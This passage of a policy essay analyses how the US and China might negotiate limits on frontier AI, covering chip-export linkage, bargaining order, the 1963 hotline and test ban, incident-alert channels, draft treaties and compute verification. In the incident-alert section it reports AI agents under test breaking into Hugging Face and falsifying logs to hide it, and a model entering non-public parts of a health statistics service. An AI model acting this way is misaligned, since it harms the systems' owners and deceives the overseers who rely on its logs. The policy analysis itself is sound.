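American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation, but the analyst Daniel Remler told the Los Angeles Times before the Shenzhen summit that China would certainly raise them. China's Commerce Ministry has since said that the November rule violates understandings between Trump and Xi, which suggests that Beijing considers the controls part of the truce.

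The American statement is hard to take literally, because in 2025 Washington changed its controls on the H20 and suspended the ownership rule as part of trade bargaining. It may mean only that Bessent will not discuss chips in the AI talks, which he wants to limit to subjects such as testing methods and an alert channel. Separating the issues this way would resemble Gorbachev's choice in 1987, and a dispute over the H200 would not have to stop the two countries from telling each other about a rogue AI agent.

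Congress could make the refusal more convincing by writing the chip controls into law. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that they were signalling a push for stricter controls on advanced chips. A statute would stop Trump from trading the controls away, but it would also prevent him from offering the concession Beijing is most likely to want in return for accepting limits. Officials who hope to use chips in a later bargain therefore have reason to oppose such a law, even though it would strengthen their position now.

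Chips are an odd thing to offer in exchange for a compute limit because they add to the computing power the limit is meant to control. In Gan's model, if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, a pause never became possible at the original monitoring cost. Selling China enough chips to win its consent could make the agreement unstable. Washington could offer rented computing power instead, since it can try to cut off a customer who cheats but cannot recall a chip from a Chinese data centre. However, this would require Bessent to offer access he has spent months trying to restrict.

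### Who has gained so far?

China has probably gained the most from linkage. Its mineral controls helped force Washington to retreat from tariffs and some technology restrictions, and Beijing can reimpose most of those controls. Trump's wish for another trade deal also slowed the response to Chinese companies renting computing power, which gave them more months of access to American chips. American manufacturers recovered part of their mineral supply, and Boeing got an order. Nvidia made some sales, but it lost far more in market value in a single day of its November scandal than China paid it in the quarter.

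None of these exchanges has visibly led to a limit on frontier AI, and there is no sign that Washington or Beijing has offered chips, minerals or tariff cuts in return for a ceiling on training runs. Good relations may help leaders talk about AI, since Trump and Xi announced their AI dialogue during the friendly meetings that the truce allowed. But Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons without a truce, in November 2024, when Washington was tightening its chip controls.

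## Does it help to settle the easy matters first?

Governments that don't combine their disputes into one package have to choose which to take up first. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the AI talks to first open a line for reporting incidents, then define shared protocols on AI agents that escape control and on terrorists seeking cyber or biological weapons, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. He did not mention a ceiling on training runs.

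A government must also decide whether to approach its rival, its allies or its own companies first, and whether to get approval at home before or after it makes an offer abroad. These choices are separate. Washington, for example, has started with a fairly easy issue but a difficult partner by discussing incident alerts with Beijing.

### Easy issues or hard ones

The usual advice is to begin with something easy. Officials learn whom to call and whether the other side keeps its promises, and leaders get a result they can announce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that quick results could build trust. They could also help Trump in farm states after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

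Some practitioners recommend starting with the hard issues. According to Busch and Horstmann's *The Game of Negotiations* (1999), they reason that opening with a hard issue conveys toughness, and that there is no sense in dealing with the easy issues if the parties can't settle the hard one.

Early agreements can also use up concessions that would be worth more in a later trade. Suppose Washington values one issue at 4 and another at 1, and Beijing values them the other way round. If they settle the issues one at a time and split each evenly, each government gets 2.5. If they wait and trade, each getting its way on the issue it values more, both get 4. Chaim Fershtman's *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (1990) finds that bargaining issue by issue can be wasteful in this way when the parties disagree about what matters most. The parties will also prefer different agendas, and may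 bargain over the agenda itself. Bessent's list for November included pre-release checks on advanced systems, which China's public summary did not mention, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

### When a small deal can help with a large one

Busch and Horstmann also built a model to find out when each order makes sense. A buyer and a seller bargain over two goods. Both sides know what one good is worth to the buyer, which makes it the easy issue. Only the buyer knows whether he values the other good highly, so the seller may ask too much for it.

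If each good changes hands as soon as the parties agree on it, they settle the easy one first. A buyer who doesn't much want the other good can show this by overpaying for the easy one and letting the other wait, since a keener buyer would lose more by waiting.

For example, let Washington be the buyer, incident alerts the easy issue and a ceiling on training runs the hard one. In invented units, the ceiling is worth 1.5 to Washington if it is keen and 0.8 if it is lukewarm. Beijing would demand concessions worth 0.75 from a keen Washington and 0.4 from a lukewarm one. If Beijing wrongly thinks Washington is keen, a lukewarm Washington that pays 0.75 gains only 0.05. It could instead give up an extra 0.24 on incident alerts and leave the ceiling for the next round, when the gain from it would be a tenth smaller. Once convinced, Beijing would ask for 0.4, and Washington would gain

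0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) − 0.24 = 0.12.

If a keen Washington tried the same tactic, it would gain 0.9 × (1.5 − 0.4) − 0.24 = 0.75, the same as it gets by making the full concession at once, so it has no reason to pretend otherwise.

Settling the easy issue first loses this advantage if nothing takes effect until everything is settled. The larger issue should then come first, because only a large issue leaves room for a concession big enough to be convincing. Busch and Horstmann find that both parties prefer agreements that take effect one at a time.

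The model supports opening with incident alerts, provided the channel starts working promptly. But the buyer in the model knows what he wants. If the president hasn't decided what a ceiling is worth to him, Beijing can't learn that from a generous American offer on alerts.

The advice is different for groups that have to decide together. Eyal Winter's *Negotiations in multi-issue committees* (1997) argues that a committee should take up its most important issues first, for efficiency and stability. The Cabinet members who argue over AI policy in the Principals Committee are more like such a committee than like a buyer and a seller. Washington could therefore reasonably begin with alerts in its talks with Beijing while its own departments begin with the ceiling in their talks with each other.

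### Whom to approach first

Signing up allies first, as negotiators are often advised to do, can keep other parties from joining. When the United States was assembling a coalition against Iraq in 1990, Israel seemed to be its strongest ally in the region. But several Arab governments might have stayed out if Israel had formally joined, so Washington started elsewhere and left Israel out. Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, adapted from an article by James Sebenius, uses the case to recommend "mapping backward". Negotiators begin with the party hardest to persuade and ask whose prior agreement would make it most likely to accept. They then ask the same about those parties, and continue until they reach someone they can approach now.

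The result depends on who is hardest to persuade. If that is Beijing, Chinese leaders would presumably first want to see American developers under some binding rule and know that they couldn't move their largest training runs to an allied country. Washington would then need to settle terms with its companies and allies before approaching China. But Trump may be the hardest to persuade. He said in May that guardrails were hard to impose while the two countries were competing, so a serious Chinese offer might do more to change his mind than offers from allies.

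The administration has started with voluntary commitments from companies. In an accord signed with Trump in September, AI companies promised to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports. An independent committee will meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have complied. Auditors who became familiar with the companies' records could later help check a compute limit, if the companies let the government see the auditors' findings.

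Britain is trying to build a coalition that it hopes will include middle powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the Group of 20 to adopt an AI safety "pact" at its Manchester summit in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico article. Few people know what the pact would contain, and Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval. Under Belfield's plan for a joint AI project, the United States and its allies would also start among themselves, running a pilot, expanding it and absorbing competing projects before they seek agreements with adversaries. By then they would have working rules that China had no part in writing, and Cai Cuihong's warning about a review system defined by Washington alone would probably apply to those rules too.

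Self-interest can also lead a negotiator to choose a poor order. Reisinger and Münster, in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, model one party that negotiates with two others in turn. The total gains are highest if it starts with the stronger bargainer. But when a deal with one of the two also benefits the other, the negotiator often prefers the less efficient order. A compute limit could be such a case, because a limit on British developers would make China safer too. The United States might therefore want to start with Britain even if starting with China would produce more safety.

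Negotiators have used sequencing with China before. Green and Sebenius (2003), in *Sequencing, Acoustic Separation, and 3-D Negotiation of Complex Barriers*, study how the American trade official Charlene Barshefsky handled talks on intellectual property. They describe sequencing as a way to build a winning coalition and overcome coalitions that might block a deal. They also discuss "acoustic separation", or framing an issue differently for different audiences. That would be difficult in the AI talks because the press has already reported that the two governments use different names for the technology.

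### Approval at home or an offer abroad

Sebenius is just as wary of the rule that a government should finish negotiating at home before it goes abroad. A delegation with prior approval knows what it can offer, as the American ozone negotiators did in 1986. But government departments may spend months arguing over terms the other side would never have accepted, and opponents of a deal get early warning. A delegation that negotiates abroad first can bring home an actual offer, which officials may find easier to judge than a hypothetical one, but it may then fail to get the offer approved.

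That risk has grown for Trump since the midterm elections. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the elections left him less room to deliver what he promises. He can open a dialogue or a telephone line without Congress, but if he promised Beijing that American companies would have to report dangerous incidents, he might need a new law and votes from the other party to pass it.

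### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union set out in 1958 to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, they started with verification. That summer, Western and Soviet-bloc experts agreed in Geneva on a network of about 180 monitoring posts. Within months, the United States produced data from new underground tests suggesting that small explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union refused to reopen the question. The governments then argued over how many times a year inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

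In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year. President Kennedy's government wanted eight to ten, and later seven. Khrushchev believed that American negotiators had told his officials that about three would be enough. Norman Cousins, an editor who carried messages between the two leaders, recounts in *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972) that Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three and the Americans had then asked for more.

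Meanwhile, the two governments settled an easier matter. Some of their leaders' messages had taken many hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, and on 20 June 1963 their negotiators signed a memorandum to set up a direct line between the capitals. FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) required each government to arrange the link on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. FAS's *Hotline* records that American officials wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation. No department had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "first step" and hoped for broader ones.

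A broader agreement followed within weeks. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect without sending inspectors. Washington had proposed much the same in 1962. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the treaty ten days later. They left out underground tests, which ended the dispute over inspections.

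The hotline probably contributed little to this success. Kennedy had announced the Moscow talks ten days before the memorandum was signed, and the negotiators used neither the hotline nor anything they had learned from setting it up.

Kennedy negotiated the test ban treaty with Moscow before securing support for it at home. He needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff to reassure the Senate, and they set conditions. To meet them, he promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better detection of Soviet tests. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

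Defenders of the partial ban note that its parties declared they would seek an end to all tests, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 repeated that aim, and that Washington and Moscow then agreed to limit strategic weapons in 1972. Critics note that the United States carried out about 330 tests before the treaty and about 700 after it, an average of two a month until testing there stopped in 1992. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 before and nearly 500 after. Much of the public had objected to radioactive fallout, and protest faded once the two countries moved their tests underground. A comprehensive treaty did not open for signature until 1996, 33 years after the partial ban.

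The critics are right that the partial ban did little to slow weapons development, and Kennedy's promises to the Chiefs gave future opponents of a full ban a testing programme to defend. But Kennedy probably could not have had a full ban in 1963. Even if the leaders had compromised on the number of inspections, they would still have had to agree how inspectors would work and how large an area they could search. The Joint Chiefs opposed a full ban, so the Senate might well have rejected it. The delay of a full ban until 1996 also had other causes, including the Reagan administration's wish to keep testing new warheads. And the partial ban was worth having in its own right, since it ended most of the fallout.

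However, the treaty did very little to prepare for later limits. It provided for no inspectors and no office to exchange information. Kennedy's promise of better detection was more useful, because a full ban required research on telling explosions from earthquakes.

The hotline's successors contributed more. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war. In 1987 they agreed to open risk-reduction centres, which at first exchanged notices of missile launches. The American centre, in the State Department, could then handle the notices that the treaty on medium-range missiles required. Starting small did help, but this benefit came 24 years after the hotline.

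### What each first step on AI would need

The same test, whether an early step leaves behind something that a limit could use, separates the proposals for AI quite sharply.

| First step | What Washington would need at home | What a later limit could use |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | A duty on companies to report, a threshold, an office on call | The reporting duty and the office |
| Shared definitions and tests | Agreement on which methods to reveal | Counting rules for compute, tests for capabilities |
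| Human control of military decisions | Pentagon rules for commanders | Little, without definitions or checks |
| Trial inspections | Companies' consent or a law, and security clearance | Trained inspectors and methods that work |
| A ceiling on training runs | An agreed number and legal power to enforce it | The limit itself, but no way to check it |
| Farm trade | No new powers over AI | Goodwill |

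Incident alerts depend on information from companies, which makes them harder to arrange than they look. Two governments can open a line in weeks, but an American president in 1963 would usually have known about a military crisis, whereas the first people to notice a runaway AI agent are likely to be engineers at its developer or its victim. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

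The difficulty showed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing for at least a week, however good their communications were. A reporting law might not have helped either. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and the reports go to a state emergency office.

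Analysts also disagree about what should trigger an alert. Triolo suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, and the company said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would have triggered an alert under Triolo's standard but probably not under Chan's.

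Without agreed criteria, an alert could even do harm. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as EconoTimes reported, that one government might mistake a technical accident for an attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and would quickly bring anything that touched nuclear command systems to the two leaders. Somebody has to classify each report within hours, so the channel needs technical staff on duty. Triolo thought they could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The American institution, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, so Bessent's channel might depend on staff who work for Lutnick, his opponent in the dispute over chips.

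Shared definitions would require less of both governments than inspections and could be nearly as useful. A compute limit needs counting rules, such as whether to add up several smaller training runs that produce one model. A capability limit needs tests that both governments accept. Before Bessent could exchange testing methods with China, federal departments would have to decide which ones they could show without revealing weaknesses in American systems. Chan suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with only a conversation about how each country sees the risks. That needs almost no approval at home, but officials would still have to write any rules or tests afterwards.

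The understanding on military AI is a larger political promise but a weaker foundation for later agreements. TechRadar noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Nobody has defined the rule either, so inspectors can't learn anything from commanders following it.

Starting with verification would do the most to prepare for a later agreement on limits. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. The two countries could try this at one data centre each before they agreed on any limit. The companies that own the data centres would have to consent or be compelled, and intelligence agencies on both sides would worry about what visitors might learn. One set of new measurements upset the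 experts' agreement of 1958, and developers could similarly undermine a method designed for large data centres if they learned to spread a training run over many sites.

A ceiling would make the purpose of the other steps clear. Departments would have to choose a number, and engineers would know what size of run they had to detect. But Trump opposes such a limit at home, and neither side could yet verify one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

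A channel for incident alerts would relieve the pressure for a limit less directly than the partial test ban did. The ban removed the fallout that people were protesting, while the channel would leave incidents as frequent as before and could give officials a growing record of them. That record would strengthen the case for a limit only if legislators could see it. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information, so most alerts may stay secret. A president could still point to the channel as proof that he had dealt with the problem.

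## What could a government sign before its departments agree?

A divided government can sign an agreement on AI if the text leaves the disputed points for later or makes the commitment easy to undo. But vague wording leaves the officials who carry out the agreement to argue over those points, and an easy exit gives the other side less reason to comply. How much Washington would have to leave open depends on what the agreement requires of each department.

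### What each term would ask of Washington

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent it.

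The table covers the main terms in this and other proposals. Each department's interest is inferred from its duties, not from announced positions. The exception is the Treasury's support for testing, because Bessent has already put pre-release checks on his list for the talks with China.

| Term | What Washington would reveal | What it would give up | Who has reason to resist | Who has reason to support it |
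|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training runs | The size and content of large runs | More capable models, including military ones | Commerce, Defense | State, Homeland Security |
| Halt to capability research | Who works on what | Better algorithms and chips | Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice | Officials in any department who fear losing control of AI |
| Chip register and inspections | Where the chips are and what they do | Secret data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies | Export-control investigators, analysts who study China |
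| Testing before release | Weaknesses of new models, test methods | Quick releases | Commerce officials who promote exports, intelligence agencies | Treasury, Commerce's AI testing centre |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Developers would need permission for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and would have to show inspectors the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training a model with a two-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Negotiators could raise both thresholds, but Commerce would probably object to the Chinese veto at any threshold. Homeland Security, which helps defend civilian computer networks, might welcome a limit on new systems that could attack them.

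A ceiling on computing power would not by itself stop AI progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could, after three years, match one that needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, more than GPT-4 used. Their draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Each government would help check the other's compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.

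This research ban would probably meet the widest resistance in Washington. Designing better chips is Nvidia's business, and the Energy Department's laboratories use advanced computing for their own work. The Justice Department would have to defend limits on what scientists may publish. Scher and colleagues point to the law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979, the Supreme Court might have ruled on whether that law violates free speech, but the government dropped the case.

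To create the register, each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each entry would give the cluster's location and, where available, the serial numbers. Owners could keep their chips but might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Officials within the same department could disagree about the register. Commerce's investigators would learn where smuggled chips had gone, while its trade officials would hear from companies that did not want foreign inspectors. Intelligence agencies would see more of China's data centres but lose some secrecy about their own.

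Testing before release is the least demanding commitment, because it delays a product without forbidding anyone to build it. Each government could test its own country's models and report only whether they passed. How much to explain about the tests is a sensitive question, because a test that shows how to make a model write working attack software would also help an attacker.

### Do the drafts assume a united government?

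Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council would decide everything by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. Scher and colleagues assume that somebody can cast the American vote. If the technical body's director lowered the training ceiling in an emergency, the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so it could lapse simply because American officials were still arguing. A government accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, while Trump's cabinet took months to agree on a chip rule.

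The draft also requires the council's consensus for a surprise inspection of a suspected site. This would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself, either because it was cheating or because its departments could not agree to let the inspectors in.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign this soon, because they think the political will is missing. An appendix describes stages that lead up to the full text. In the first, the two leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Later stages would add private yearly reports on powerful systems, notice of large training runs and joint trials of verification. Even the opening promise would need the consent of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which plan American cyber operations. In another appendix, the researchers recommend that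 a White House-led body take charge of AI strategy, which suggests that they consider coordination at home unfinished.

Belfield assumes less agreement at the start. In his plan, an International AI Agency would grow out of work that national AI safety institutes already do. The institutes would test new models, compare methods and agree on common standards before the agency checked compliance and tried out inspections. The plan is based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Departments could accept the early steps without agreeing on the final one. But the plan relies on domestic regulation that a new president can cancel, as Trump did with the 2023 executive order that Belfield was partly building on.

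Belfield also discusses a rival proposal for an international body that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies and data centres. Washington could then choose its own methods, and foreigners would see less. But Beijing would have to trust an American regulator, which might belong to the department that had opposed the agreement.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, which recommends its "Plan A" in the form of a story. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the proposal's call for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* as a deal to slow down, share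 information radically and spread AI's benefits widely.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal at its most basic. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that each could work on safety without fearing that the other was cutting corners. A contributor to the scenario writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the American government comes to want this after a series of alarming events convinces it that AI is spiralling out of control and that America cannot slow down alone because China would continue. The story begins after Washington has largely made up its mind about the danger, so it shows what a convinced government might do but gives less guidance to a delegation whose Treasury and Commerce secretaries are still arguing.

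### What would inspectors learn?

Departments that guard secrets have a reason to resist inspection even if they want the other side to comply. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that many agreements are never made because each side must see enough of the other's weapons to notice cheating, but what it sees may also help it plan an attack. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where some of the sites inspectors wanted to search were also tied to Saddam Hussein's personal security.

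Suppose inspectors' access is scored from 0 (they see nothing) to 10 (they see everything). If China needs access of at least 6 to detect an illegal training run and the Pentagon will allow at most 4, no inspection plan will satisfy both, even if both governments would prefer an agreement to a race. A technique that could detect the run with access of 3 would make a deal possible, much as cheaper monitoring does in Gan's model.

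The chip register shows how serious the problem could be. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in declared sites, partly because such sites are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. Another article of their draft permits sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort, against forbidden AI projects. The register would look like a list of targets to a Pentagon planner. Inspectors in a data centre might also learn about military work, customers' private data or the design of unreleased models.

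Engineers have several ways to limit what inspections reveal. One is to monitor a site from outside. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile factory, and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter. For a data centre, inspectors would measure electricity use and heat. Ansari rates such monitoring as ready for finding large clusters of chips, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. No published study shows how often it would raise a false alarm.

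Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long and how they are connected. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But because most large computing jobs will be legal, even software this accurate could raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are illegal training runs, and the software is 95 per cent accurate for both legal and illegal jobs. It would raise about 59 alarms, of which fewer than 10 would be real. Inspectors would then have to visit dozens of innocent sites, or the two governments would have to argue over which alarms to ignore. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested this software against a user who deliberately disguises the work.

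Slower cables between chips could make some inspections unnecessary. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so inspectors could install cables that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training them, without looking at any data. This would stop working if researchers found a way to train over slow connections, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict such research.

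Meters inside the chips would reveal the least, since they could report only a total. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's software. A stronger design would pass all data to and from the AI chip through a separate monitoring processor in a sealed case. Engineers do not yet know how much this would slow the chip down. Ansari argues that governments should ask for seals that reveal tampering, as the IAEA does, instead of waiting for hardware that no state could break. This lower standard would help, but engineers still have to build the meters.

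Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, and think engineers could fit secure monitoring to existing chips within one or two years of developing it, if governments were already tracking the chips. Until then, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access. At the speed they assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so annual inspections would be of little use.

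The draft allows more automatic monitoring and less foreign access at military and intelligence sites. The Pentagon could accept that more easily, but a government that wanted to cheat would do so at one of these sites. Washington could exclude them for now and still learn something from inspecting commercial data centres. But it could not then claim that the agreement ruled out a secret Chinese military project, as officials who distrusted China would rightly point out.

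### Signing now and arguing later

A political statement is the easiest text to sign. It creates no legal duty and needs no vote in the Senate, but it gives the Commerce Department no new power over American companies. Governments may still keep such a promise for years. Carter signed SALT II in 1979 but asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Neither country ratified the treaty, yet both said they would respect its main limits. Opponents of the treaty in Washington needed only a presidential decision to end American compliance. In November 1986, after accusing Moscow of violations, the Reagan administration put one more bomber with cruise missiles into service than the treaty allowed.

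SALT II contained numerical limits, but the "minimum guardrails" reported from Shenzhen are undefined, so a department could hardly violate them. A promise to prevent "unacceptably dangerous training runs" would be almost as vague. State and Commerce could both support it because each could interpret it as it liked. Commerce would then decide what was unacceptable when it wrote the rule, and Beijing might not learn the American position until then.

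Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for approval at home. International law permits this if the negotiating states agree, and a state can normally stop by announcing that it does not intend to join. Major trading countries applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948, promising to follow most of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. The arrangement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. For years it protected older practices that broke the rules, including the American Selling Price, which Congress refused to abolish in the 1960s.

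A president could provisionally apply only the terms he already had the power to carry out. He might open some government data centres to a trial inspection, but he would probably need a new law to cap a company's training runs. Provisional application would therefore suit the register and the inspections better than the ceiling. It would also begin with the government's own chips, and Defense has the most to hide there.

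Departments that can't agree on a limit may agree to let experts choose it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body would propose changes to the training ceiling, the size of cluster that countries must declare and the list of forbidden research. The United States and China could veto any of them. The two governments wouldn't need a new treaty each time algorithms improved, but the departments would have to argue over each proposal and over whom to send to the body.

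American courts might also refuse to enforce the experts' decisions. Members of the Montreal Protocol can agree on details after ratification, such as how much of an ozone-damaging pesticide a country may still use. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that such decisions were not binding law in the United States. It warned that enforcing them could raise constitutional problems, because Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring an American agency to turn each new ceiling into a domestic rule, but the question would then return to Commerce.

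A reservation lets a state accept a treaty while excluding or changing some of its terms for itself. For example, Washington might accept inspections except at military sites. In an agreement between two countries, a reservation amounts to a new offer because the other country must accept the change, and Beijing would presumably ask for the same exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its main articles, but the law Congress passed to carry it out lets the president refuse an inspection that he thinks may threaten national security. Congress could write a similar exception into the law carrying out an AI agreement if negotiators left it to deal with the Defense Department's objections.

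Review dates let a department that loses the first argument try again. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years, but the agreement would continue unchanged unless both governments consented to a change. A deadlock in Washington would therefore favor supporters of the limit. It would favor opponents if the agreement instead expired unless both governments renewed it.

### When should a limit end?

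Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines this choice for a ceiling on training compute and surveys treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets a condition, such as success, that would end the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim.

Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, listed here from most to least important. A good condition should show accurately whether AI has become safe enough, leave governments some freedom to change their minds, make it easy for all parties to tell when they have met it, and resemble conditions that have worked before. Finke's grades are qualitative judgments.

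| When the limit ends or loosens | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Governments' freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a party leaves after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
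| When safety work has progressed far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| On conditions the parties will set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed end date for the limit is simple, but it may arrive before AI is safe. Companies that expected the limit to end could spend the last year preparing to expand. A period without accidents can also be a misleading test for lifting the limit, because dangerous systems may follow harmless ones once the limit is gone. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident to stop it from being lifted.

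Progress on safety is the most accurate condition, but governments would need experts to judge it. If the experts estimated the overall chance of catastrophe, governments might disagree with them about which risks matter, so the experts could instead set specific problems for researchers to solve. Finke gives an example of how hard it is to choose a reliable test. In one trial, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

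The paper therefore recommends that governments set the conditions later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer similarly committed its members to research and left binding cuts for the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would reverse the order, applying the ceiling at once and giving a new organisation five years to work out when it should rise. If the governments could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

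This would suit the US government fairly well while its position is unsettled, because Defense and State could accept a temporary ceiling without agreeing on what would make AI safe. They would still have to agree on the ceiling, which Trump has so far opposed. Extending it would also need both governments' consent, so an American department that disliked the limit could try to delay a decision until the limit expired. An agreement signed in 2027 would reach that deadline in 2032, during a presidential election.

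A government could leave sooner if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke recommends four months' notice, because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The signatories would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. But the United States and China already have large data centres. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in about two and a half days. Four months' notice would protect the other side only if inspectors stayed until the end and that side could start preparing its own run in the meantime.

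Scher and colleagues propose making withdrawal much harder. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and remove its large chip clusters from its territory or destroy them. This would reassure Beijing that Washington could not use the agreement to prepare for a race. But the Defense Department would be very unlikely to let a president sign an agreement that required the country to give up its AI hardware in order to leave.

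Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as support. The treaty is weak support because any member could end it after 1936 with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934.

Making exit easy to win Defense's support could lead China to refuse the agreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that a five-year limit is worth 2 a year to China, but China must give up 6 at the start by cancelling training runs and admitting inspectors. If the agreement is sure to last, China receives 10 and signs. If China sees a 10 per cent chance that Washington will leave at the start of each year, including the first, it expects 7.4 and still signs. If the chance is 25 per cent, it expects 4.6 and refuses.

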